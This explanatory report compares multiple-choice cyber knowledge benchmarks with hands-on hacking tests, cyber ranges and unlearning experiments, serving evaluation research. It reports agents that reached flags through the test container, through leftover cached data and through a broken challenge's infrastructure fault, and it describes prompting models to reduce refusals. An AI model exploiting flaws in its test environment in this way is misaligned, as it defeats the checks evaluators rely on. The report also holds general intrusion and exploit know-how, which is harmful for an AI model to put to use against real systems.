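# Cyber capability measured by knowledge questions and by hands-on hacking tasks, and what the difference implies for biological risk

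## What does each kind of cyber test ask a model to do?

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude can read and write computer code, a skill that can also help someone break into a computer system. An attacker needs a vulnerability and an exploit. A vulnerability is a mistake in software or its set-up that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of that mistake. AI companies, governments and academics test how well models can find vulnerabilities and produce exploits.

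A question set is a written exam, usually multiple-choice, that the model answers without acting on any system. In a hands-on test, the model gets tools and a running system, and the tester scores what the model achieves there. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests leading models, recalled that many evaluations in 2023 were graded questions and answers. The institute skipped that stage and started with hacking puzzles.

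Testers of biological risk can't let a model help someone make a weapon, so much of their evidence comes from question sets. In cybersecurity, testers can give the same model both knowledge questions and tasks close to real hacking, which makes it a good place to learn how well scores on the questions reflect practical ability.

The formats below run from the least to the most realistic.

| Format | What the model receives | What it may do | What counts as success |
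|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | A question and, usually, four answers | Choose one | The right answer |
| Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge | A goal, some files, often a small server with a planted flaw | Run commands for a limited number of turns | A secret string, the flag |
| Exploitation task | Real software with a known flaw | Run and probe the software in a closed environment | A working attack or, in milder versions, a crash |
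| Cyber range | A starting point on a simulated network and a final objective | Move from machine to machine | Steps completed, or the objective reached |
| Open vulnerability discovery | A codebase or network, with no pointer to a flaw | Search wherever it likes | A flaw that a person or a program can confirm |

### One flaw in three formats

RSA is a standard method of encryption. Its public key consists of two numbers, a modulus and an exponent. Anyone can encrypt a message by raising it to the exponent, dividing by the modulus and keeping the remainder. Decryption works the same way with a private exponent. In a sound key, the modulus is the product of two large secret primes, which are needed to compute the private exponent. If a programmer mistakenly uses a single prime as the modulus, anyone can compute the private exponent, because it is the inverse of the public one modulo (modulus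 − 1).

With modulus 101 and public exponent 3, the message 5 encrypts to 24, because 5³ = 125 = 101 + 24. Since 101 is prime, the private exponent is the inverse of 3 modulo 100, which is 67 because 3 × 67 = 201 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 100. Dividing 24⁶⁷ by 101 leaves remainder 5, the original message.

A knowledge question would state that an RSA key has a prime modulus and ask why that makes the scheme weak. The flaw is given, so the model only has to recognise the reason. In a CTF challenge, the model would receive the short program that made the key, the public numbers, the ciphertext 24 and an instruction to recover the flag. It would have to notice that the modulus, 101, is prime, compute the private exponent, 67, decrypt the ciphertext and submit the flag. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026)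 describes a real case from Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level challenges. Amazon's model saw at once that the modulus was prime and wrote a script that decrypted the flag.

In a real code review, the same few lines would sit somewhere in a very large codebase, and nobody would have said that anything was wrong. The program would encrypt and decrypt correctly and pass its ordinary tests. The mathematics would be no harder, but the model would have to choose to test whether the modulus is prime, out of thousands of possible checks.

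### Question sets

WMDP-Cyber, the best-known question set on hazardous cyber knowledge, has 1,987 expert-written questions with four options each. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the model each question without worked examples and take as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it scores highest as its next output. The model does not have to write out any reasoning, and it has no tools.

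Written questions are easy to produce in large numbers. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) lists nine written cybersecurity benchmarks with between 1,000 and 80,422 items each, and leaves out Cybench because it is interactive. Language models wrote and checked the 30,000 four-option questions in the paper's own benchmark, and people audited samples.

A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose it knows a share of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. Then the share it knows is (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75:

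- accuracy 70%: (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60% known
- accuracy 40%: (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 20% known

After correcting for guessing, a model with less than twice another's raw score may have three times its corrected score. The correction is crude because a model that can rule out two wrong options guesses correctly more often than chance, and the formula counts those extra correct guesses as knowledge.

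Even a corrected score may have limited proxy validity, which is the degree to which a test score supports conclusions about the capability it represents. Li and colleagues argue that low scores are more informative than high ones, because a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of an attack. A low score is weaker evidence for a model with web access, which can look up what it does not know.

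### Capture-the-flag challenges and Cybench

Capture-the-flag (CTF) contests began as a sport and teaching tool for people. Organisers build a program or server with a deliberate weakness and hide a flag where only someone who exploits the weakness should be able to read it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) turned 40 of these challenges into a test for language models: 17 from the HackTheBox competition, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from Glacier and two from HKCert. Sixteen concern cryptography, so a Cybench score depends to a large extent on solving cryptographic puzzles. Eight concern web security, and six concern reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does. Forensics and a miscellaneous category have four each. Only two are "pwn" challenges, which involve taking control of a program or machine through a flaw in its software.

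A language model only produces text, so a tester has to connect it to a computer with software called a harness, which gives the model tools, memory and a loop for acting. In each round of Cybench's standard harness, the model writes a short reflection, a plan and one command. A machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux stocked with security tools, executes the command. The next prompt contains the output, the original instructions and the last few exchanges. A model working without guidance gets 15 rounds. The evaluator awards 1 for the right flag and 0 for anything else.

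One challenge, MOTP, is a website that demands a password and three one-time codes. The model can read the site's source code, which contains the administrator's password and a faulty check on the codes. It must find both flaws and use them against a separate live server, because the copy it can read holds only a dummy flag.

Models in 2024 failed most challenges outright, so Zhang and colleagues also split each one into questions with short answers, for partial credit. On the MOTP challenge, OpenAI's GPT-4o got four of five right, including the flag. It failed to identify which file contained the faulty check, even though it needed that flaw to reach the flag, so a model can complete a task and still get a question about it wrong.

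Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of Cybench challenges by first-solve time, which is how long the first team in the original human contest took to solve each one. These times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They are a better measure than the usual points, which organisers assign by guessing the difficulty before anyone has tried the challenge, but some are imprecise. HackTheBox published no first-solve times, so Zhang and colleagues took the eight teams that had solved every challenge and counted from the start of the contest to the earliest solve among them. That count includes any time the team spent on other challenges first, and it misses faster solves by teams outside the eight. Both HKCert times are estimates from chat announcements. First-solve times also come from the fastest of several hundred or several thousand teams, so they don't show how long an ordinary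 professional would need.

In 2024, first-solve time nonetheless clearly separated the challenges models could solve from those they couldn't. Without guidance, no model solved a challenge with a first-solve time above 11 minutes. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the eight models tested, solving seven of 40 challenges (17.5%). Those scores are now out of date. In results AISI published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

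A model's score can depend on the harness as well as the model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced single commands with a live terminal session, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20% and GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%. With 40 challenges, that is a gain of one challenge and a loss of three, so neither change deserves much weight. GPT-4o failed some challenges because it kept leaving out the newline character that makes a terminal run a command, which is better evidence of the harness's effect than the scores are.

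Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test, through the harness, the prompt, the number of attempts and the removal of refusals. Zhang and colleagues told each model that it was a cybersecurity expert doing an assessment, to reduce refusals, and gave OpenAI's o1-preview a much larger output limit because it often returned nothing under the normal one. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), which presents a set of 15 challenges, argues that only a model's best-performing elicitation should count in important decisions such as regulation. That seems right where danger is the concern, since an attacker also has time to tune a harness. OpenAI's o1 models did poorly on the 3CB challenges because of aggressive safety filtering, so their results don't show how skilled they are. A poor hands-on result shows only what the testers managed to bring out.

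Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' Cybench tests with the standard harness, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the challenges in a single attempt and 17.5% when the best of three attempts counted. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). An attacker who can practise in private needs only one success, but pass@1, the single-attempt rate, is the better guide when the target raises an alarm at the first failure.

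A flag proves that the model obtained the string, but not how. In early Cybench runs, one agent reached the challenge server through the container software that ran the test, and another found the flag in leftover cached data. Zhang and colleagues fixed both problems. They also note that OpenAI once gave o1-preview a broken challenge, which the model completed through a fault in the test's infrastructure.

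### Exploitation tasks on known flaws

More realistic tests use flaws from real software instead of planted ones. In *CyberGym* (2025), the model receives the code of an open-source project and a description, typically about 24 words long, of a known vulnerability. It must construct an input that triggers the vulnerability. A sanitizer, a tool that checks a running program for illegal uses of memory, reports any crash.

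*ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether an agent can go beyond crashing a program and take control of it, which is much harder. It has 898 tasks drawn from vulnerabilities in popular software, each in its own closed environment. To succeed, an agent has to work out how the program arranges its memory, build inputs that meet tight constraints and get past the defences in modern systems. The agent still knows from the start that a flaw exists, unlike an attacker facing an unfamiliar product.

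### Cyber ranges

AISI points out that even expert-level CTF challenges test specific skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. A cyber range is a simulated network built to test whether a model can carry out such a chain. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with four subnets and about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it.

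The objective is to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model must, among other things, scout the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer software. A run may use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The harness condenses older material so the model can continue.

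AISI reports how many runs reach the end and how many steps the average run completes. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, with an average of 22 steps. In May, AISI reported that a newer version finished six of ten. Partial scores are harder to interpret. The steps come in sequence, so a model that gets stuck on the twelfth is not tested on the thirteenth. The test also cannot distinguish a lack of hacking skill from an inability to sustain a long plan, a limit that The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) mentions.

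"The Last Ones" has a route in that its designers planted, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models began with a network connection but no login to the Windows domains, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

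The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the range had automated protection but nobody to respond to an intrusion, and one set of Windows defences was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, a loophole like those found in Cybench. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, 2026).

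### Open vulnerability discovery

Zero Energy overlaps with the most realistic format, in which the tester neither plants a flaw nor points one out. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) applies this format to source code. The agent explores a project, looks for a flaw, builds an input that demonstrates it and writes a patch. The scoring again relies on sanitizer crashes, which restricts the test to memory errors in C and C++ programs. Logic errors, injection flaws, most web security problems and RSA keys with a prime modulus cause no such crash, so a model would get no credit for finding them.

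Tests without an automatic grader also lack an answer key. A person has to check any flaw the model reports, and if it reports none, the tester can't tell whether it missed one or there were none to find.

The consultancy Booz Allen tested models on a planted flaw and on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large production library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* (2026). Every model scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero on the genuine one. One of them analysed the vulnerable component correctly and then judged it safe. The evidence is thin, because it concerns a single real flaw and the consultancy's report also states that Anthropic's frontier models did spot it. Still, a multiple-choice question about a stated weakness could not reveal that a model can analyse a component correctly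 and then reach the wrong verdict.

### Comparing scores and judging danger

Percentages of right answers, flags and completed steps have no common unit, so a comparison between formats usually starts from rankings. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Without ties it equals 1 − 6S / (N(N² − 1)), where N is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. For four models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 on a question set:

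- ranks 2, 1, 3, 4 on a hands-on test: S = 2, correlation 1 − 12/60 = 0.8
- ranks 4, 3, 2, 1 on a hands-on test: S = 20, correlation 1 − 120/60 = −1

A high value means that the two tests rank the models in much the same order. It doesn't show whether any of the models is dangerous, because the order could be the same whether all of them were harmless or all were a threat.

How dangerous a model is depends partly on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model's help than with the other resources available. Amazon's safety framework uses uplift to define its cyber threshold, which a model crosses if it enables a non-expert to find and exploit high-value vulnerabilities beyond what existing public tools and research allow. None of the five formats measures uplift directly, because the model works alone in each. AISI did not measure how much the Zero Energy models could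 help a human attacker.

Krishna and colleagues first let Nova 2.0 Lite attack practice networks by itself, then supplied extra context where it failed, and finally had people work with it interactively. They saw a marginal improvement in cloud security testing, within 10% of the human baseline, and concluded that the model stayed below the threshold. The company was evaluating its own product, but the study compared people using the model with a human baseline, which counting flags cannot do.

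## What does a score on WMDP-Cyber measure?

When Li and colleagues released WMDP in 2024, most tests of dangerous knowledge in language models were private. AI companies and governments wrote their own, which covered a few specific scenarios, and outside researchers had few tests they could use. WMDP gave them a common test, with sections on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues intended the score to be a public proxy for hazardous knowledge and to give researchers a target for unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model. They also suggested that a score above some threshold could trigger closer testing, for example by experts who try to misuse the model.

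### How Li and colleagues wrote the questions

The cyber questions follow four stages of an attack. In reconnaissance, attackers gather information about a target. In weaponisation and vulnerability discovery, they look for a flaw and write an exploit for it. In exploitation, they launch the exploit, and in post-exploitation they try to keep control of the machine undetected. Academics and technical consultants wrote questions that an attacker might face, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The whole benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop.

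An appendix to the paper lists the cyber questions by category:

| Category | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 295 | 13% |
| Reconnaissance | 21 | 1% |
| Discovery: assembly review | 410 | 18% |
| Discovery: function review | 380 | 17% |
| Discovery: packet dissection | 300 | 13% |
| Discovery: other | 365 | 16% |
| Exploitation | 272 | 12% |
| Post-exploitation | 182 | 8% |

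Almost two-thirds of the questions concern weaponisation and vulnerability discovery. Li and colleagues focused on this stage because it is often the hardest. Writing an exploit for a valuable target can take years, but far less skilled attackers can use it once someone has packaged it. About half of all questions deal with assembly code (the low-level instructions that a processor executes), functions or network packets, so the overall score depends heavily on how well a model reads code and data. The score contains almost no information about reconnaissance, which only 21 questions cover. If a model gets half of those right, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way.

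These counts add up to 2,225, more than the 1,987 questions in WMDP-Cyber today. The appendix also lists 1,520 biology and 412 chemistry questions, for a total of 4,157, the benchmark's size when it was first published. The abstract now gives 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, breaks down into 1,273 biology, 1,987 cyber and 408 chemistry questions. The benchmark therefore now has 247 fewer biology, 238 fewer cyber and four fewer chemistry questions, but the appendix table still shows the old counts. Li and colleagues give no reason for the cut. The shares in the table are only approximate for the current set, and scores from the two versions may not be exactly comparable.

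Li and colleagues couldn't ask about the most dangerous knowledge, because a public benchmark containing it would help attackers. They wanted questions between harmless facts, such as what ransomware is, and knowledge they would not publish, such as how to attack a power grid. To find them, they looked for precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. A precursor is something a person learns before the dangerous part, such as reverse engineering before vulnerability research. A neighbour is a less sensitive question on a closely related topic. A component is one part of a weapon, such as a cyberweapon's payload, its trigger or its way of infecting a target. Where components also have peaceful uses, they favoured questions about those used mainly for attack.

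Experts then flagged questions they considered sensitive, and Li and colleagues immediately dropped them. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. The cyber questions didn't get this extra check because most of the advisers' concerns were about biology and chemistry. Lawyers also helped assess the benchmark against US export controls.

The one complete item that Li and colleagues print is a biology question. It asks which of four mutations often appears when poliovirus adapts to cell culture, and a model can answer it by recalling a single published finding. Many cyber questions need some working out. Here are two invented examples, in the style of the packet and function categories:

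- *A TCP packet has the flags value 0x12. Which step of opening a connection is it?* The options are the first request, the server's reply, the final acknowledgement and a reset. The value is 0x10 (acknowledge) plus 0x02 (synchronise), which makes it the server's reply. The question tests whether a model knows the layout of a packet and can decode a number.
- *A C function reserves 8 bytes, then writes a zero at every position from 0 to 8. How many bytes does it write outside the reserved space?* The options are 0, 1, 8 and 9. The answer is 1, because the valid positions are 0 to 7. The question tests whether a model can trace a loop and notice a classic mistake.

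### Scores in 2024 and 2026

Li and colleagues tested three models on the cyber questions in 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored highest, at 51.8%. The most recent scores here come from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assessed its coding model, Code World Model (CWM), and three others. The scores in the last column are corrected for guessing.

| Model | Tested by | Accuracy | Share known, corrected |
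|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Li and colleagues | 42.9% | 24% |
| Yi-34B | Li and colleagues | 45.8% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | Li and colleagues | 51.8% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Meta | 61.4% | 49% |
| CWM | Meta | 63.6% | 51% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Meta | 69.0% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 70.5% | 61% |

Meta's margins of error are about two points either way, so Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder are too close to separate, and so are CWM and gpt-oss-120b. All four are open-weight models, which anyone can download. None is among the strongest models of late 2026, so these scores don't show how close the test is to saturation.

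Some of the rise in scores since 2024 may come from letting models reason before they answer. Li and colleagues did not allow this. Meta allowed up to 65,536 tokens of output and, in its default prompt for CWM, told the model to reason before responding. Writing out its reasoning lets a model trace a loop or decode a packet, which probably helps more on the cyber questions than it would on a test of pure recall.

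### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can sometimes pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question without knowing the subject, for instance when the correct option is the longest or the wrong ones are implausible. To deal with such shortcuts, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, made two alternative versions of the biology questions only. One is a more robust multiple-choice subset, and the other uses a cloze format, in which a model fills in the answer instead of picking a letter. An easy basic check on the cyber questions would be to show a model only the four options for each question and see whether it scores above 25%. Li and colleagues report no such check for any of the three subjects.

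Shortcuts would also make scores too high even after the correction for guessing. Suppose a model could pick the right answer to 20% of the questions from the options alone. With no knowledge of cybersecurity, it would get those right, plus a quarter of the remaining 80% by guessing, for a total of 40%. Its corrected score would be 20%, as if it knew a fifth of the material.

The answer key may also contain errors. Two experts checked each question, but Li and colleagues publish no error rate. If 5% of the keyed answers were wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 95%. An error rate like that matters little while the best model in the table scores 70.5%, but it could decide which model ranks first among those near the top of the scale. Checking a large question set takes a lot of work. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports 672 hours of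 human review and another 100 hours of corrections for a separate set of 11,050 cybersecurity questions written by GPT-4-Turbo.

Li and colleagues worry most about memorisation in the biology questions. They drew many of these from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, and they accept that a model may repeat a fact from a paper without understanding it. They report no measurement of memorisation for the cyber questions. The benchmark has been public since 2024, so any model trained since then may have seen the cyber questions and their answers.

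Li and colleagues checked the biology questions, but not the cyber questions, against more dangerous material. They had removed 122 sensitive questions and kept them as a private set. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is reasonable evidence, though from only two models, that scores on the public questions can stand in for scores on more hazardous ones. Li and colleagues also cite it as a demonstration that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. That doesn't follow, because the private set also tests only knowledge, and no model had to carry out a task.

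### What happens when the score is forced down?

Unlearning could better test whether WMDP-Cyber is a valid proxy for hacking ability. If hacking depends on the knowledge that the benchmark measures, removing that knowledge should make a model worse at hacking as well as at the questions.

The unlearning method in Li and colleagues' experiments, CUT, changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. For a topic such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), they tell the original model that it is a novice, then tell it that it is an expert, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. The result, h, is a direction that represents not knowing about the topic. Training then minimises the sum of two errors:

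- L_forget = average of ‖M_new(x) − (M_old(x) + c·h)‖² over texts x about hacking
- L_retain = average of ‖M_new(x) − M_old(x)‖² over texts x from Wikipedia
- L = L_forget + α·L_retain

M_old and M_new are the activations of the original model and the model being trained. The first error pushes the new model's activations on text about hacking towards a novice's, and c sets how far. The second error keeps its activations on ordinary text close to the original model's, and α sets the balance between the two errors.

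CUT worked well on the WMDP-Cyber questions, lowering Zephyr-7B's score from 42.9% to 24.9%, which is what guessing would give, and Yi-34B's from 45.8% to 29.2%. It also removed a good deal of ordinary knowledge along with the hazardous kind. Yi-34B's overall score on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, dropped only from 72.9% to 69.0%, but its score on the exam's computer security questions fell from 84% to 46%, and on college computer science from 67% to 52%.

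It's also unclear how much knowledge CUT erased. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. That suggests the knowledge was gone, or at least well hidden. But after they applied CUT to a third model, Mistral-7B, and trained it further on cybersecurity text, its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. The paper is inconsistent about which text they used. In the main description, they name the harmless collection, on subjects such as databases and operating systems, but in the caption to the results they name the hacking collection. If the harmless text was enough to restore the score, most of the hazardous knowledge must still have been in the model.

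Li and colleagues never gave an unlearned model a hands-on test, so their experiment doesn't show whether hacking ability fell with the score. Such a test would have shown little in 2024, when even the best models failed most Cybench challenges. A small model like Zephyr-7B would probably have solved almost none even before unlearning, so its score could hardly have dropped. Today's models solve many more, so a drop would be easier to see. If one of them fell to 25% on WMDP-Cyber but still solved as many challenges as before, the questions would be measuring something that those challenges don't require. If it solved far fewer but could still program as well as before, that would be good evidence that the questions measure something hacking requires.

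It would be difficult to lower the score without damaging the model's programming ability. *SHRED* (2026) took keywords from each correct answer and searched for them in the texts that Li and colleagues supply for unlearning. At least one keyword turned up for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cyber answers, and many of the matches were coincidences. The search was crude because it counted only words of seven or more characters, so it would miss a short numerical answer even if the text explained it. Still, the result fits the make-up of the questions. A model can learn to trace a loop from any programming text, so removing texts about hacking leaves that skill in place, and removing the skill itself would make the model a worse programmer.

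*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes a test for this kind of damage. A language model sorted the WMDP-Cyber questions into 25 topics and wrote 100 new questions on them, with the same technical depth but without harmful intent. An unlearning method that removes only hazardous knowledge should leave a model's score on the new questions unchanged.

Developers can also filter hazardous texts out of the training data. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the company excluded operational hacking content, such as malware source code and collections of exploits, from the training data for its open-weight model Beam. Beam still solved nine of 14 easy challenges and about half of 21 medium ones in a private CTF set, roughly in line with comparable open-weight models. This suggests that a model can solve many CTF challenges without much explicit hacking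 material in its training data. The evidence is weak, because the comparison is with other companies' models, which differ from Beam in many other ways, rather than with an unfiltered version of Beam. The report also lists filtering tailored to individual harms as future work, so a fair amount of hacking material may have remained in the training data.

Wang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, adding knowledge. They used their 11,050 questions to find gaps in what 12 models knew, which were most noticeable in specialised tools and uncommon commands. They then supplied the missing knowledge and retested the models on three existing benchmarks, where the added knowledge corrected up to 84% of earlier errors. Knowledge clearly matters for some security work, but the benchmarks covered threat intelligence and vulnerability management, and none required the model to break into a running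 system.

### When is a low score reassuring?

The best-controlled experiment on removing knowledge comes from biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with the same design and the same amount of text, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. To build the filter, they used a language model to extract key terms from the biology papers that Li and colleagues supply for unlearning. The strong filter dropped any document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A weaker version used a trained classifier in the final phase to restore documents that had been caught by mistake.

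The filtered models did badly on WMDP-Bio, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times more training than models protected by earlier methods could withstand. In these models, unlike in the unlearned Mistral-7B, a low score did mean that the knowledge was missing.

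O'Brien and colleagues then put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might. The filtered models could use it, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to work with them. A low score on questions answered from memory is therefore reassuring only if nobody can give the model the facts, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to a search engine. Circuit breaking, a second defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, gave some protection when the facts were in the prompt. No combination of defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the facts.

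Deep Ignorance doesn't establish whether the filtered models would be less useful to someone planning an attack. O'Brien and colleagues built them to answer single questions and didn't train them to hold a conversation or use tools. In both biology and cybersecurity, these experiments show that developers can lower a model's score, but not that its practical ability falls as well.

A low WMDP-Cyber score may be even less reassuring than a low biology score, because a model with a terminal can look things up without a search engine. It can open a tool's manual, read the target's source code, or try a command and learn from the error message. Looking things up makes up for not knowing a command, but it's little help to a model that can't understand the code it's reading. A low score on the assembly and function questions would therefore be more reassuring than a low score on the questions about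 particular tools, but Li and colleagues and Meta both report only a single figure for the whole cyber set.

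## Do question sets and hands-on tests rank models in the same order?

On the evidence so far, question sets and hands-on tests rank models in only roughly the same order. Both separate weak models from strong ones, but they often rank models of similar strength differently. Comparing the rankings requires scores from the same models on both kinds of test, which few developers publish. In its safety report on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI lists CTF challenges, an exploitation benchmark called CVE-Bench and a cyber range under cybersecurity, but no question set. Amazon and xAI, the company behind the Grok models, publish both kinds of score.

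### Four models in CAIBench

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines existing and new cyber tests. Its question sets include SecEval, which has over 2,000 multiple-choice questions in nine areas such as web security and cryptography, and 4,500 questions from CyberMetric. Its hands-on tests include Cybench, Base (an easier set of 23 capture-the-flag challenges), and ten small cyber ranges. Four models have scores on both the questions and the challenges. Two, alias1 and alias0, come from Alias Robotics, where most of the paper's team works. A third, Qwen3-32B, is an open-weight model from Alibaba.

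| Model | SecEval | CyberMetric | Base | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 72% | 89% | 67% | 31% | 50% |
| alias0 | 78% | 88% | 67% | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 87% | 58% | 28% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71% | 88% | 45% | 10% | – |

From best to worst, the models rank alias0, alias1, Qwen3-32B, GPT-5 on SecEval and alias1, GPT-5, alias0, Qwen3-32B on Cybench. The two ranks differ by 2 for alias0 and GPT-5 and by 1 for alias1 and Qwen3-32B. The squared differences sum to 10, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 60/60 = 0. Among these four models, the order on SecEval does not help predict the order on Cybench.

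Four models are far too few to settle the question. If two tests are unrelated, Spearman's correlation across N models has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.58 for four models. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so unrelated tests would agree perfectly by chance one time in 24. Two tests that generally agree fairly well could also easily produce a correlation of 0 in a sample this small.

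The result also depends heavily on the choice of hands-on test. SecEval's correlation rises from 0 with Cybench to 0.74 with Base, after an adjustment for the tie between alias1 and alias0. Base and Cybench are both CTF sets, yet their correlation with each other is only 0.63. The three models with cyber range scores rank in the reverse of their SecEval order. Relying on only one of these results could make question sets look like either a good guide to hands-on performance or a misleading one.

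Much of the SecEval order is noise. With about 2,000 questions, the margin of error is about two points either way, so the differences between three of the four models, which scored 70%, 71% and 72%, are too small to rank them. Only alias0 stands out, and it did much worse than alias1 on Cybench. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues used 35 of the 40 Cybench challenges, though they give the number as 38 when describing the collection. If the total is 35, alias0 solved about five and alias1 about 11.

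The better evidence in the table is that models with nearly the same question scores can differ widely on hands-on tasks. GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B are one point apart on both SecEval and CyberMetric, but GPT-5 solved nearly three times as many Cybench challenges. All four models score between 87% and 89% on CyberMetric, while their Cybench scores run from 10% to 31%. Knowing that a model scored 88% on CyberMetric would therefore be little help in predicting where in that range its Cybench score falls.

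Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that knowledge of cybersecurity doesn't imply an ability to attack or defend. They cite the gap between scores of 70–89% on knowledge and 20–50% on execution. That gap is weak support for their conclusion, because harder questions or easier challenges would shrink it, and two of the four models already score 67% on Base. Even a large gap wouldn't show that the tests rank models differently, since the rankings would be identical if every model scored exactly 40 points lower on Cybench than on SecEval.

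There are two other reasons for caution. First, the company was comparing its own models with competitors' in a harness it also develops, and the choice of harness can affect results. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that a good match between model and harness improved results by up to 2.6 times in contests where teams attack each other's systems while defending their own. Second, the comparison leaves out Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has no question scores but solved 46% of the Cybench challenges, the highest score in the paper.

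### Five Grok models on WMDP-Cyber and Cybench

CAIBench doesn't include WMDP-Cyber. The most useful source that does is a series of xAI model cards, the reports that developers publish about a model and its safety tests. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives one score on WMDP-Cyber and one on Cybench. xAI repeated both tests for a coding model (*Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card*, 2025), a cheaper and faster model (*Grok 4 Fast Model Card*, 2025), and two later general models (*Grok 4.1 Model Card*, 2025, and *Grok 4.20 System Card*, 2026).

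| Model | Date of card | WMDP-Cyber | Cybench | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 79% | 43% | No safeguards |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 62.1% | 22.5% | No safeguards; near-release version; tools allowed, including search |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 81.4% | 30.0% | No safeguards; near-final version; reasoning on |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 84% | 39% | No safeguards; reasoning on |
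| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 91% | 53% | Before safeguards; single agent |

Correcting for guessing would lower all the WMDP-Cyber scores but leave their order unchanged. Grok 4.20 comes first on both tests and Grok Code Fast 1 comes last on both. Grok 4 is fourth on the questions and second on the challenges, while Grok 4.1 and Grok 4 Fast each rank one place lower on the challenges than on the questions. The squared rank differences add up to S = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Two unrelated tests would agree at least this well about 12% of the time.

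The two tests put eight of the ten possible pairs of Grok models in the same order. Both exceptions involve Grok 4. Grok 4.1 scored five points higher than Grok 4 on WMDP-Cyber but four points lower on Cybench. Grok 4 Fast scored about two points higher than Grok 4 on WMDP-Cyber but solved only 12 Cybench challenges, while Grok 4 solved 17. xAI concluded that Grok 4 Fast remained below Grok 4 in dual-use capabilities (those with both harmful and legitimate uses), which is consistent with the two models' Cybench scores but not their WMDP-Cyber scores.

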